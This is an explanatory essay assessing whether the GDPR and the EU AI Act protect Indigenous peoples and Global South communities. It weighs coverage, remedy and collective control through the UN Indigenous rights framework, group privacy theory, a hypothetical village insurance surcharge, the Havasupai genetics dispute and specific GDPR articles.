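# Do the GDPR and the EU AI Act Protect Indigenous and Global South Communities?

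## The two laws, the communities and three tests of protection

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Union passed in 2016 and has applied since May 2018, is the EU's main law on personal data. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, is its law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, describes the Act as the first comprehensive legal framework on AI anywhere. Governments outside Europe have modelled their own laws on one or both. But European institutions wrote these laws, and both give rights mainly to individuals. Do laws of this kind protect communities that live outside Europe, or that hold their land and knowledge in common, and do they give those communities any say over the data that describes them?

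### The GDPR

The GDPR applies to personal data, which the European Commission, in *Data protection explained*, defines as any information about "an identified or identifiable living individual". This includes names, home addresses, facts that identify someone only in combination, and records without a name that somebody could still trace back to a person. The person the data is about is the data subject. The controller is the company, hospital or ministry that decides why and how to process the data, and it has most of the duties under the law.

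The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) allows a controller to process personal data only on one of six legal bases. Consent is the best known. The others are a contract with the data subject, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a task in the public interest, and the controller's legitimate interests, unless the data subject's interests outweigh them. Much lawful processing therefore happens without the data subject's consent. Data subjects can still ask to see their data, have it corrected and, in some cases, have it deleted.

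Each member state has a supervisory authority, a public regulator that investigates breaches and imposes fines. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's global annual turnover, according to the Council of the EU. For less serious breaches, the limit is €10 million or 2%, according to the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators. Individuals can complain to the regulator, go to court and claim compensation. They can also challenge the regulator's decision in court.

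### The AI Act

The AI Act, by contrast, regulates uses of a technology and imposes stricter duties on riskier uses. The European Commission explains in *Scope and objectives* that a system's risk class depends on its intended purpose. For example, the Act's special rules don't cover face matching that unlocks a phone, but police may run live face recognition on a crowd only in narrow circumstances.

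The AI Act's top tier consists of nine banned practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and indiscriminately scraping face images from the internet to build a recognition database. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth, on AI that produces child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, starts in December 2026.

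High-risk systems are the category below banned ones and include software that sorts job applications, scores exams, rates borrowers or examines visa requests. Their providers must assess risks, use good datasets, keep logs and make human oversight possible. Public bodies that use such systems must first assess the effect on fundamental rights. None of these duties applies yet. An amending law of July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

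The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the large models on which other companies build their products. Since August 2025, providers of these models have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used for training. A model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations counts as a systemic risk unless its provider shows otherwise, and the provider must test for serious dangers and reduce them. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Most AI systems in use fall into none of these classes and carry no new duties.

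### Who the communities are

More than 476 million people are Indigenous, about 6.2% of humanity, according to the United Nations (2026) in its magazine *UN Chronicle*. The figure is rough because many states do not count their Indigenous populations. *Right of Indigenous Peoples to data* (2025), a study by the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which advises the UN Human Rights Council, gives two examples. Cameroon's last census, in 2005, produced no data by ethnic group, and Kenya counted members of specific Indigenous peoples for the first time in 2019. The study adds that some states still deny that they have Indigenous peoples at all. Peoples whom a state does not recognise will have trouble exercising any right they hold as a people, whatever a data law provides.

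Indigenous peoples governed themselves before the present states existed, and many signed treaties with the colonisers as separate nations. Carroll, Duarte and Liboiron argue in *Indigenous Data Sovereignty* that the basic mistake is to see an Indigenous people as an ethnic minority with particular privacy needs. In their view, Indigenous peoples are "rights-holders, not stakeholders", and someone who wants their data is dealing with a government rather than consulting an interest group.

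The Global South is a looser category, covering the countries of Africa, Latin America, developing Asia and the Pacific. It only partly overlaps with the Indigenous world, since the Māori and the Sámi live in rich countries and most people in the Global South are not Indigenous. Its governments and communities can also have conflicting interests. A government may want data in order to tax, plan or attract investors, while a community it governs may have good reason to withhold that data.

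India's programme to digitise land records is one example. Adivasi communities, as many of India's Indigenous peoples call themselves, often hold land collectively. The digital records had no proper place for customary collective ownership, and the Expert Mechanism writes that the programme dispossessed Adivasi communities as a result. The evidence is thin, since the claim is a single sentence without figures and relies on a submission from the advocacy group IT for Change. But the explanation is plausible, and this kind of harm doesn't require a foreign company, so a law that moved control of data from companies in California to the Indian government would not have protected these communities.

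### The international standard

Indigenous peoples can judge such laws against the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted on 13 September 2007. The Declaration is founded on self-determination, a people's right to decide its own political status and pursue its own development. Under Article 18, Indigenous peoples also have the right to take part in decisions that would affect their rights, through representatives they choose by their own procedures. Article 31 gives them the right to maintain, control, protect and develop their cultural heritage and traditional knowledge, including seeds, medicines and oral traditions.

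The Declaration has no article on data, and the Expert Mechanism's study is the UN's fullest attempt to work out how it applies to data. In the draft of May 2025, the Expert Mechanism found a right to access and control data "implied" in several articles, including 18 and 31. In the final version of August 2025, it stated outright that the Declaration affirms this right.

Three definitions from the study matter here.

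- **Indigenous data** is data, information or knowledge in any format that is "about, from or may affect Indigenous Peoples". It can include their languages, genetic data, environments and resources. A satellite image of a forest can be Indigenous data although it identifies nobody.
- **Indigenous data sovereignty** is an Indigenous people's right to own and control its data, to have access to it and to keep it in its own hands. It covers data that comes from the people and concerns its membership, knowledge, customs or territories.
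- **Indigenous data governance** is the right to decide which Indigenous data others collect and use, how and why, together with the rules and bodies that put those decisions into practice. Companies and governments can adopt it. Sovereignty is something that only the peoples themselves can exercise.

These definitions only partly overlap. Indigenous data includes anything that "may affect" a people, a potentially enormous category, while sovereignty applies to data that derive from them. The Expert Mechanism, which mentions supermarket loyalty schemes among the many sources of data, concedes that the same rights cannot apply uniformly to every kind of data and every holder, but it does not specify which rights apply to which data and holders.

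The Expert Mechanism writes that sovereignty must extend to non-personal as well as personal data, and to algorithmic models and AI systems, which goes much further than European data law. If a company trained a speech model on recordings of an Indigenous language, the people would have a claim on the model as well as the recordings. This idea, too, came from IT for Change. It appears in the body of the study but is not explicitly repeated in Advice No. 18, the list of recommendations in the annex. The Advice does tell states and companies to respect Indigenous governance when AI systems use the data. In the final version, the Expert Mechanism also added that regaining control of data that outsiders took without consent should count as a remedy, and that museums, archives and universities should give such data back.

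The study also applies the principle of free, prior and informed consent to data. This means that a people agrees through its own institutions, without pressure, before the decision and with full information. The principle is familiar from disputes over mines and dams, but its use for data is newer, and the record is mixed even where a state has tried it. The Expert Mechanism lists Colombia's 2018 census among its examples of a consent process in Latin America, but elsewhere reports that census-taking in Colombia left Indigenous peoples distrustful of how others would use the results.

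None of this binds governments as a treaty would. The Declaration is a General Assembly resolution with political weight, and the UN Human Rights Council, in *Human rights and Indigenous Peoples* (2025), credits it with influencing several constitutions and statutes. The study has less authority. It comes from the Expert Mechanism, which Docip (2025), a documentation centre for Indigenous peoples, describes as a subsidiary body that provides the Council with expertise and advice. The Council responded to the study in resolution 60/13, adopted on 6 October 2025 according to the American Society of International Law's *Rights of Indigenous Peoples Interest Group Newsletter* (2025). It took note of the study and encouraged states "to consider implementing" the advice, which is about the mildest form of approval in UN language.

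Treaties address the subject only marginally. The Expert Mechanism reads the International Labour Organization's 1989 convention on Indigenous peoples as implicitly requiring the collection of statistics about them. A 2024 World Intellectual Property Organization treaty requires patent applicants to disclose the origin of genetic resources and associated traditional knowledge when an invention depends on either, but it has no provision on sharing the profits.

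The EU accepts the standard. Its statement to the Expert Mechanism's *19th Session* (2026) reaffirmed the Declaration and called for Indigenous peoples to take part in designing and governing AI that affects them, with respect for their consent and for "Indigenous data governance". A diplomatic statement creates no rights, but it makes it fair to judge the EU's own laws by this standard. At the same session, the Asia Indigenous Peoples Pact, in *EMRIP19 Agenda Item 8* (2026), asked for more than the 2025 study had given. It wanted specific guidance on AI and wanted companies prevented from commercialising Indigenous knowledge and languages without collective consent, meaning the consent of the people as a whole as well as that of individuals.

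The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance are a shorter standard for day-to-day practice. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of Indigenous data experts, released them in September 2019. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Advice No. 18 recommends CARE to states and companies as a baseline wherever a people has no data rules of its own. The principles are voluntary, and nobody can sue over a breach.

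All these standards are for Indigenous peoples. A poor neighbourhood in Lagos or a village of non-Indigenous farmers in Bihar cannot rely on the Declaration, although data about them may do the same kind of damage. Such communities can still ask for a say over data, but they have less international law to support them.

### Coverage, remedy and control

Whether a law protects a community depends on coverage, remedy and control. These are easy to confuse, but a law can do well on one and badly on another. Coverage is whether the law applies to the community and to the data in question. Remedy is whether someone can stop a breach or obtain compensation for it. Control is whether the community itself decides how others use the data.

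Genetic research illustrates the difference. Carroll and colleagues describe how Indigenous genomics researchers insist that DNA is "on loan" to a project and never a gift, because the usual practice of individual consent conflicts with collective control. Suppose a university in an EU country collects saliva from two hundred members of an Indigenous people and gets a signed consent form from each. The GDPR applies, since DNA in a named person's file is personal data. If the university misuses a sample, the donor can complain to the regulator and sue. The GDPR therefore passes the coverage test and, at least for the donors, the remedy test.

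Now suppose the people's council had refused the study because the results would reveal something about ancestry or disease in the whole people, including those who gave no saliva. That refusal would have no force under the GDPR, and the two hundred signatures would be enough for the study to go ahead. The law fails the test of control because the council would have no say over who uses the results or for what.

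A defender of the GDPR could reply that this is how it should be, and that a council's veto would deny a woman who wanted to take part a choice about her own body. Collective consent only partly answers this objection. Because individual consent is still required, a council cannot force anyone into a study, but it can keep a willing person out.

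## Can rights held by individuals prevent harm to groups?

The council in the genetics example could not stop the study because the GDPR gives its rights to donors one at a time. A number of legal scholars and philosophers think this is a general weakness of data protection law, one that affects many people besides Indigenous peoples. Their argument has four steps:

1. People who analyse large amounts of data mostly want to know about groups, and they act on groups.
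2. What they learn from some people's data affects other people who share a trait with them.
3. The rights in data protection law belong to the people whose data somebody holds, so the others cannot use them.
4. Rights of this kind are therefore not enough to prevent harm to groups.

### How data about some people affects others

Taylor, Floridi and van der Sloot (2017) observe in the essay collection *Group Privacy* that large-scale analysis is rarely about anyone in particular. An advertiser looks for dog owners and a bank looks for likely defaulters, whoever they are. In *Big Data and Large Numbers of People*, Floridi compares most of us to sardines. A sardine may think the net is meant for it, when it is meant for the shoal. He calls it a dangerous fallacy to suppose that a law protecting each person's data will automatically protect the group.

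Removing names does little to change this. In 2013 the phone company Orange gave researchers the calling records of five million subscribers in Côte d'Ivoire, after anonymising and blurring them. In a chapter of Taylor and colleagues' book, Linnet Taylor cites later work showing that an analyst could still use a single anonymous heavy caller in those records to locate that caller's social group. She also quotes the director of a UN data project, who said in 2012 that an Indonesian phone company could tell customers' religion from how they used their phones. This is a second-hand report of a company's boast, but if it was true, someone could use such records to find a religious minority without knowing any names.

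The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen worked out the second step most fully in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021). Viljoen distinguishes the "vertical" relation between a person and the company that collects their data from the "horizontal" relations between that person and everyone who resembles them in some way. In one example, a photograph of one person's tattoo helps to train software that police then use to label a stranger with a similar tattoo as a gang member. The stranger never dealt with the company and agreed to nothing. Viljoen argues that most of the value of data comes from horizontal relations, so better consent forms would not solve the problem.

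Some uses of data do not fit this picture. A stalker or a debt collector is looking for one particular person, and individual rights suit such cases well. But the argument holds as long as a large share of data use fits the picture, and it plainly does.

### A village of 1,000 people

A hypothetical example shows what data subjects' rights can and cannot do. In a village of 1,000 people in an EU country, 200 volunteer for a university's study of kidney disease. The university finds the disease in 30 of them, deletes everything that could link a result to a person, and publishes the village's rate as 15%, compared with 5% nationally.

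A health insurer reads the paper. Treating the disease costs the insurer €400 a year per patient, so until now it has added €20 (5% of €400) to every premium. It now adds €60 for anyone with an address in the village. Each of the 1,000 villagers pays €40 more a year, or €40,000 in total, and €32,000 of that comes from the 800 who never took part.

The insurer may also have overestimated the village's disease rate, because people who feel unwell are more likely to volunteer for a medical study. If the other 800 villagers have the disease at the national rate, the village has 70 cases, 30 among the volunteers and 40 among the rest. The true rate is then 7%, and the surcharge should be €28.

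Which rights could each villager use?

| | Against the university | Against the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| The 200 volunteers | Withdraw consent and ask for deletion, but only until the university anonymises the results | See their own file, correct their own details, perhaps have a person review an automated price |
| The 800 others | None, since the university never held their data | The same as the volunteers |
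| The village as a body | None | None |

A volunteer cannot withdraw her result after publication, because the GDPR does not apply to anonymous data and the university no longer knows which result is hers. Withdrawing earlier would have made almost no difference to the village. Each volunteer had a right to withdraw only their own data, so about 21 of the 30 with the disease would have had to withdraw together to bring the published rate down to 5%.

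All 1,000 villagers do have rights against the insurer, which holds their names and addresses and attaches a surcharge to them. A villager can ask for her file and find the surcharge there. If software alone set the price, she may be able to have an employee review it. But the employee can confirm the price, since her address is correct and the university did publish a rate of 15%. She could argue that the 15% became data about her once the insurer put it in her file. The insurer would answer that the figure is an accurate report of a study of the village.

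So the rights of data subjects do not prevent this harm. But a law against pricing health insurance by village would protect all 1,000 people without giving the village a right of its own, and nobody would have to decide who speaks for the village or who belongs to it. Discrimination law might also help if most of the villagers came from an ethnic minority. Bart van der Sloot, whose chapter in Taylor and colleagues mentions a similar insurer, thinks that existing law deals fairly well with discrimination against a person based on a group profile, but does little about the profile itself or the policies that others base on it.

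### Three different claims

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating group harm, group privacy and the rights of peoples as one idea.

Whether a group has been harmed is a question of fact. The 1,000 villagers pay more because of where they live, and anyone who thinks they have rights as individuals can object to that without believing that villages have rights too.

Group privacy is a claim about who holds the right to privacy. Taylor and colleagues describe it as a move from "their" privacy to "its" privacy, meaning from the members' to the group's. Floridi's chapter uses a pile of books to explain two views of it. On the moderate view, a group has privacy only because its members do, just as the pile is flammable because each book is. On the strong view, privacy belongs to the group alone, just as the pile can be too heavy to lift although each book is light. Floridi's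 example of the strong view is a private funeral, where it would be odd to say that each mourner separately has a right to the privacy of the occasion.

Like the pile's weight, the village's disease rate of 15% describes the whole and not any one member. Each villager either has the disease or doesn't, so publishing the rate doesn't clearly invade any individual's privacy. This is a good reason to think the moderate view leaves something out, but a weaker reason to give the village a legal right, because a fact about a group can do harm even if it isn't the group's secret.

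Alessandro Mantelero, a lawyer who wrote another chapter in the book, avoids the problem of secrecy by defining "collective privacy" as the right to limit the harm that invasive or discriminatory data processing can do to a group. His example is a credit score for a small area, which marks everyone living there as a likely defaulter whatever their own record. Even residents who don't mind companies using their data share an interest in not living in a place that lenders avoid.

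A people's collective right differs from the privacy of a group created by profiling. Floridi usefully compares group privacy to a nation's right of self-determination, which the nation holds as a whole, but a nation exists before anyone analyses it. "People with an address in the high-risk area" are a group only because an insurer defined that area. Van der Sloot notes that members of a minority usually want to belong to it, whereas people in a profile may mainly want the profile to disappear.

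An Indigenous people therefore does not have to win the philosophical argument about group privacy, because its claim to decide rests on self-determination rather than proof of harm. The council in the genetics example could refuse even a harmless study. A law that prevented every group harm in the village example would still give an Indigenous people no control over its data.

### The Havasupai case

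The best-known dispute involves the Havasupai, a people of about 650 who live in and around the Grand Canyon in Arizona. Amy Harmon reported on it in the *New York Times* in April 2010, when the dispute ended. Starting in 1990, members of the tribe gave blood to Arizona State University researchers for what they understood to be research on diabetes, which was common among them. The consent form was much broader and covered behavioural and medical disorders.

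Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the ancient migration of peoples into the Americas. The migration research contradicted the Havasupai's own account of their origin in the canyon. The tribe learned of the other uses in 2003, after Carletta Tilousi, a member, attended a doctoral presentation at the university. The tribe banned the university's staff from its land and sued, as did some of its members. A trial court dismissed the claims, but an appeals court revived them in 2008. The geneticist in charge, Therese Markow, maintained that the donors had agreed to wider research.

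In the settlement of April 2010, the university's governing board agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members of the tribe, return the blood samples and give the tribe other help. Both sides of the debate about group rights can cite this outcome. The donors had an ordinary individual complaint, because researchers had used their blood in ways the donors said they had never agreed to. But the findings about inbreeding and origins concerned all 650 members of the tribe, including those who gave no blood, and no individual donor could have settled that issue with the university. The tribe could act for everyone because it had a government, land from which it could exclude researchers, and the means to sue.

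The case is less useful as a precedent because the parties settled and no court decided whether a people has rights in its members' samples. It also differs from the village example because the Havasupai donors could complain that somebody had misused their samples, whereas the university in the village did everything it had promised.

The theory does not establish how common this kind of harm is. Taylor writes that the three cases in her chapter show potential rather than actual harm. The case closest to actual harm is a Harvard project that analysed satellite images of the conflict in Sudan to document attacks on civilians. The images showed groups, not recognisable individuals. Nathaniel Raymond, who ran the project, told Taylor of "circumstantial and anecdotal evidence" that people on the ground were acting on its reports, for good or ill.

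Group harm may be hard to find because its victims don't know about it. The villagers might blame inflation for a higher premium. Documented cases could therefore be scarce even if the harm were common, but they would also be scarce if it were rare. To find out how common it is, researchers would need a different approach, such as comparing premiums before and after a health study in places that did and did not take part.

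### Two ways of building groups into data law

Mutiro (2023), in *The Future of EU Data Protection Law for Collectives*, recounts that six European countries, among them Austria, Denmark and Norway, extended early data protection laws beyond individuals to groups. The laws varied in whom they protected, but often covered companies and other legal persons. One reason for the extension was the balance of power, since organisations faced the same growth in automated processing as people did. Sweden, France and Germany refused, partly because they held that privacy and personal integrity can belong only to individuals. Luxembourg and Italy later dropped their protection for groups, and the GDPR protects only natural persons.

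Mutiro wants the EU to reverse direction and learn from ubuntu, a southern African ethic summed up in the Zulu saying "a person is a person through other people". The term covers varied practices, but Mutiro describes their core as a mindset that puts the group's welfare above the individual's. Mutiro denies that this makes individual rights subordinate. In the version Mutiro adopts, people pursue their own good by pursuing the community's, so individual and collective protection depend on each other.

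Mutiro drafts four principles for the GDPR, each from a value in ubuntu:

- **Interdependence.** Whoever processes data that relates to a group must protect the rights and interests of the group as well as those of its members. Companies do not count as groups here.
- **Relationality.** Whoever processes one person's data must protect other people and collectives whose data is inherently connected with it.
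- **Responsibility.** Controllers must keep the risk and harm to groups to a minimum.
- **Dignity.** Controllers must respect the dignity of the people and groups that the data came from, and must not process it for trade, whether or not anyone is identifiable.

These principles would have changed what happened in the village. Relationality would cover the 800 people who never volunteered. The university might have met the duty of responsibility by publishing a rate for the whole district instead of naming the village. The dignity principle would have prevented it from selling the figures to the insurer. Read literally, that principle would also end most of the trade in market research and statistics, and Mutiro does not say how to limit it.

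The four drafts place duties on controllers but give groups no way to enforce them, since no group gets a representative, a veto or a way to complain. Mutiro sees an advantage in the EU being able to adopt the drafts without changing its system of rights. But that system relies on individual claimants, so enforcing the new duties would depend on them too. The drafts would also give communities in southern Africa no say, because European regulators and courts would decide what ubuntu requires. Mutiro leaves open whether the principles fit European legal culture and whether they could feasibly be added to the GDPR.

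Mantelero wants independent experts to assess the social and ethical risks of large-scale analysis before it begins, under the supervision of data protection authorities. The authorities would bring in associations that represent the affected interests, and companies would pay fees to cover the cost. Medicines regulation already works in a similar way, since a company seeks approval before it sells a drug. If such a system had existed in the village example, the insurer would have had to justify its surcharge before charging it, and the experts might have noticed that 200 volunteers were a poor sample.

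This is a more practical answer to group harm than a list of principles, because it doesn't depend on villagers discovering what has happened to them. Mantelero acknowledges that it needs authorities with money, technical skill and independence from government and business. Communities would be heard, but the authority would make the decision.

### Who speaks for the group, and who disagrees

Unlike an individual, a group needs a representative, who may not deserve the role. Van der Sloot gives the example of the family. The law long treated the father as its representative, and feminist writers showed how the privacy of the home then protected men who abused their wives and children. Raymond told Taylor that community consent has the same problem, because it is "gendered, class-based and ethnic". For example, a village council of older landowners may not mention what younger women want.

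Defenders of collective rights can point to areas where the law already deals with this problem. Trade unions and works councils negotiate over surveillance at work because a single employee can't realistically refuse it. Consumer associations act for buyers who have never met. Mantelero thinks consumer law is the better model for data, since people grouped by a profile don't know each other and can't elect anyone. An Indigenous people is in a much stronger position than a consumer group because it has its own institutions and membership rules. These settle who may speak for the group, but they don't guarantee that every member is heard.

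Even when a group's representative is fair, some members will disagree. Some of the villagers with kidney disease may want the university to publish the rate and name the village, since that could bring them a clinic. Mantelero replies that certain interests, such as equal treatment and a clean environment, belong to everyone whatever individuals prefer. This resolves the surcharge case but not the clinic case, where members have good reasons on both sides. Group data often does good. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, for example, researchers used phone records to find people who had fled the capital, so that others could direct cholera prevention to them.

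In the village, the law could resolve the conflict by letting the university publish its result but forbidding insurers from using it to set prices. Rules about use will often be better for dissenters than a veto over research, but they will not satisfy a people that objects to the research itself, as the Havasupai objected to the study of their origins. In such cases the dissenting member and the people want incompatible things, and Mutiro's appeal to complementarity gives no rule for choosing between them.

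### Groups that do not know they exist

Most groups in data analysis have no council and no dissenters, because their members don't know the group exists. Helm's *Group Privacy in Times of Big Data. A Literature Review* identifies this lack of awareness as one of the main problems algorithms create for group privacy. The groups are also extremely numerous. Floridi points out that *n* people can form 2^*n* groups, counting the empty group and groups of one, so three people can form eight. For the 1,000 villagers, the number of possible groups has 302 digits.

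No law could give rights to all of these groups in advance, and Floridi thinks no law needs to, because the act that creates a group also gives it a possible claim to privacy. An analyst creates a group by starting with a purpose and picking the traits that matter for it. A shop that wants to reach pregnant women in Oxford, for example, defines them as a group by choosing to target them.

This addresses the philosophical worry about whether such groups are real, but a practical problem remains. Floridi accepts that the people in a profile may never find out about it. A group's members also change constantly as the analyst adjusts the criteria, and one person may belong to a thousand groups at once. The book's editors admit that giving each group a right to defend its interests would be "an almost Sisyphean task". They suggest that authorities should be able to investigate without a complaint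 and before processing starts.

A duty on the analyst that a regulator enforces is sensible, but it does not give the group a right. For groups that exist only in a database, the theory of group rights therefore amounts to a case for better regulation. Group rights make more sense for groups that can use them, such as a people, a village or a union.

### When the state claims to be the community

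Governments can also use the language of community rights for their own purposes. In July 2020 a committee of experts appointed by the Indian government published a draft framework for non-personal data. The committee, led by Kris Gopalakrishnan, a co-founder of the software company Infosys, proposed giving communities rights in data about them and requiring companies to share some of that data for public purposes. The aim was partly economic, since large platforms had gathered data from millions of Indians and the committee wanted Indian firms and public bodies to benefit from it too. One member, Parminder Jeet Singh, came from IT for Change, whose ideas later influenced the UN study.

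A community would act through a "data trustee", the body closest to it and best able to represent it. The committee expected the trustee to be part of the government in many cases. Its examples included the health ministry as trustee for data about diabetes among Indian citizens, and a residents' association for data about local waste. A revised draft at the end of 2020 opened the role to non-profit organisations as well as public bodies. India's data protection act of 2023 left out the scheme and covers only personal data.

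The proposal gave more weight to group interests in anonymous data than the GDPR does. It would have moved some power away from the platforms, much of it to ministries. A state acting as trustee can decide that the community's interest is the same as its own, and Adivasi communities in dispute with officials over land records would have little reason to accept it as their representative. If the trustee were a residents' association, the people whom the data describes could at least attend its meetings and replace its officers. The draft shows that the term "community data" means very little unless we know who picks the trustee and who can remove it.

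### Individual rights as the foundation

The remaining objection is that although groups suffer harm, group rights are the wrong place to start. Individual rights protect people against everyone, including their own council, union or state. Without them, a group right could become another way to control the group's members.

Individual rights have also produced results for whole communities. Van der Sloot describes *Guerra v. Italy* (1998), in which people living near a fertiliser factory complained to the European Court of Human Rights that the authorities had not given them the information they needed to judge the danger. The Court found a breach of their right to private and family life. In later environmental cases, it held that people likely to be affected by a factory, road or airport must be able to take part in the decision. The Court does not accept that groups as such hold the right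 to privacy, but it reached something close to a community's right to participate by starting from the rights of residents.

Unlike those residents, who knew the factory was there, people whom an algorithm has sorted usually cannot identify a source of harm. Quirine Eijkman's chapter in Taylor and colleagues describes how human rights organisations challenged mass surveillance in court. The US Supreme Court ruled that they had no standing to sue. A Dutch court let a similar case proceed but found that the claimants could not prove harm to themselves or to the people they represented. Courts that require proof of personal harm will miss a practice that affects everyone slightly if no one can prove it affected them.

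Another defence is that data protection law was never only about individual rights. In *From Privacy to Infrastructure Regulation*, Yang and Yan (2026) argue that we should see it as regulation of infrastructure, with duties of fairness and accountability that apply to the whole system through which data flows. They think the GDPR already works partly this way, though imperfectly, and they want to shift the emphasis from individual control to institutional accountability. They also argue that a law people understand as protecting individual privacy may have little legitimacy in Asian and African societies where that idea is foreign or matters less.

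This argument shows that the GDPR is more than a set of consent forms. It also supports much of the critics' case, because it relies on duties and regulators to do what individual rights cannot. Most contributors to *Group Privacy* want to add to individual rights, not replace them, so the two sides are close on that point. In the village, one woman's request for her own file may reveal the surcharge to the other 999 people, but whether they can then get rid of it depends on whether any law forbids the surcharge itself.

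## What the GDPR's text covers and leaves out

In the village example, the GDPR applied to the people in the study but not to the disease rate. Both results follow from particular articles. The law protects more people outside Europe than its critics often suppose, but it leaves out much of the data that matters most to communities.

No article of the GDPR gives a village council the right to refuse a study. Whether the rights it does grant work in practice can't be learned from the text alone, since that depends on regulators, money and whether anybody complains. Where the GDPR leaves a gap, a national law, a contract or a university's ethics rules may still protect a community. Nolan (2023) argues in *The Individual in EU Data Protection Law* that a description of the individual's formal role in the law is incomplete unless it also covers the law's assumptions about what a person is.

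### Who the GDPR protects

The GDPR applies regardless of nationality, although people often describe it as a law that protects Europeans. Article 3 has two main rules, one for organisations established in the EU and one for those outside it.

Under Article 3(1), the GDPR applies when a controller processes personal data in the context of the activities of an establishment in the EU. The same rule covers processors, which handle data on a controller's behalf. An establishment can be a head office or a branch, as long as it does real work through stable arrangements. The processing can happen anywhere in the world, and the people whose data is processed can be anywhere too. Under Recital 14, in the law's explanatory preamble, protection extends to natural persons "whatever their nationality or place of residence".

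Article 3(2), which covers organisations with no establishment in the EU, is much narrower. It protects only people who are in the Union, and only when the organisation offers them goods or services or monitors their behaviour there. A shop in Nairobi does not fall under the GDPR merely because someone in Paris can open its website.

If a university in Leiden analyses the DNA of a Quechua-speaking farmer who lives in Peru, the GDPR applies to her data as it would to a Dutch patient's. If only a hospital in Lima holds the results, the GDPR does not apply. It also does not apply when an American company with no office in Europe tracks her phone in Peru, although it would if the company tracked her during a trip to Madrid. A Spaniard who lives in Lima and uses a Peruvian bank has no more protection under the GDPR than his Peruvian neighbours.

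Multinationals are harder to classify. Most American and Chinese AI companies have their EU headquarters in Ireland, according to the campaign group noyb (2026) in *AI*. If such a company has users in Peru, whether the GDPR applies to their data depends on whether the company processes it in the context of its Irish office's activities or only its parent's. A company may be able to influence whether the GDPR applies by choosing which subsidiary runs the service.

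The GDPR does not apply to data processing for national security or for member states' work under the EU's common foreign and security policy, wherever the people concerned are. Both can involve data about people abroad. A separate EU directive covers police work.

The GDPR protects people as individuals, which is a large advantage for Indigenous peoples. The farmer has rights against the university in Leiden without having to prove that she is Quechua, and whether or not Peru recognises the Quechua as a people. Members of a people whose government denies its existence have the same rights as anyone else.

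Those rights are harder to use from Peru. Article 77 lets every data subject complain to a supervisory authority, including the one in the country where the alleged breach took place, so the farmer could complain to the Dutch regulator. To sue, she would have to go to a Dutch court, while a data subject living in another EU country could usually sue at home.

She would also have to know that the university has her data. If the university obtained it from the hospital in Lima, Article 14 would normally require the university to inform her within a month. But the article makes an exception where informing her is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, and it mentions research as a case where the exception may apply. The university would then have to protect her interests in some other way, for example by publishing the information it would otherwise have given her. A notice on a Dutch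 university's website might meet this requirement without reaching anyone in a village in the Andes.

### What counts as personal data

Article 4(1) defines personal data broadly. Someone may be identifiable from a name, a location or facts about their "cultural or social identity". The definition still has three limits that matter to communities.

The GDPR covers only data about living people. Recital 14 excludes legal persons, so a herding cooperative or a tribal corporation has no rights under the GDPR in data about itself. Recital 27 excludes data about dead people, although member states may make their own rules for it.

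The third limit is identifiability. Under Recital 26, a person is identifiable if the controller or another person could identify them by means reasonably likely to be used, given the cost, the time and the available technology. Information that cannot be linked to a person in this way is anonymous, and the GDPR does not apply to it, even when researchers or statisticians use it. A dataset that is anonymous today may become personal data if somebody publishes a second dataset that is easy to match with it.

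Pseudonymised data is an intermediate case. A controller pseudonymises a file by replacing the names with codes and keeping the key separately. Anyone with the key can still identify people, but a company that receives only the file may not be able to.

In September 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on such a file in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025). After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, asked former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It passed some of the comments, pseudonymised, to the consultancy Deloitte. Some of the commenters complained that the SRB had not told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, ruled in their favour. A lower court annulled that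 decision in 2023, and the EDPS appealed in the case known as *EDPS v SRB*.

The Court of Justice held that an opinion is information about the person who holds it, so the comments related to the people who wrote them. It also held that pseudonymised data is not always personal data for a recipient, who may have no realistic way to identify anyone. But the SRB could identify the commenters when it collected their comments, so it had to tell them about Deloitte in advance, whether or not the data was personal data for Deloitte. The Court sent the case back to the lower court.

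The ruling concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but it also matters for the GDPR because the two laws define personal data and pseudonymisation identically, as the law firm Baker Botts explains in *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*. Lawyers call the Court's view the "relative" approach because the same file can be personal data for one organisation and not for another.

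Suppose the university in Leiden holds 200 villagers' answers to a health survey and sends them to a drug company without the key. The university must tell the villagers beforehand that the company will receive the data. But if the company can't identify the villagers, it may be able to analyse the village's health without any duties under the GDPR. Once the company has the data, the villagers have little power over what it does with the data.

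### Ethnic origin, genes and research

Article 9 prohibits processing certain kinds of data, including genetic data, health data and data that reveals racial or ethnic origin or religious beliefs, unless one of ten exceptions applies. This protects minorities, since a controller can't compile a list of named Roma or Sámi people just because the list would be useful.

The best-known exception is the data subject's explicit consent. Another, in Article 9(2)(j), covers scientific research, statistics and public-interest archives. It requires a basis in EU or national law, and that law must be proportionate and include safeguards. Where such a law exists, the GDPR may allow a researcher to use someone's genetic data without their consent.

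Research also has privileges elsewhere in the text:

- Article 5 treats research as compatible with the purpose for which someone first collected the data.
- Article 17 removes the right to deletion where it would make the research impossible or seriously impair it.
- Article 89 lets EU or national law restrict the rights to see data, correct it, limit its use and object to it, if those rights would have the same effect on the research.

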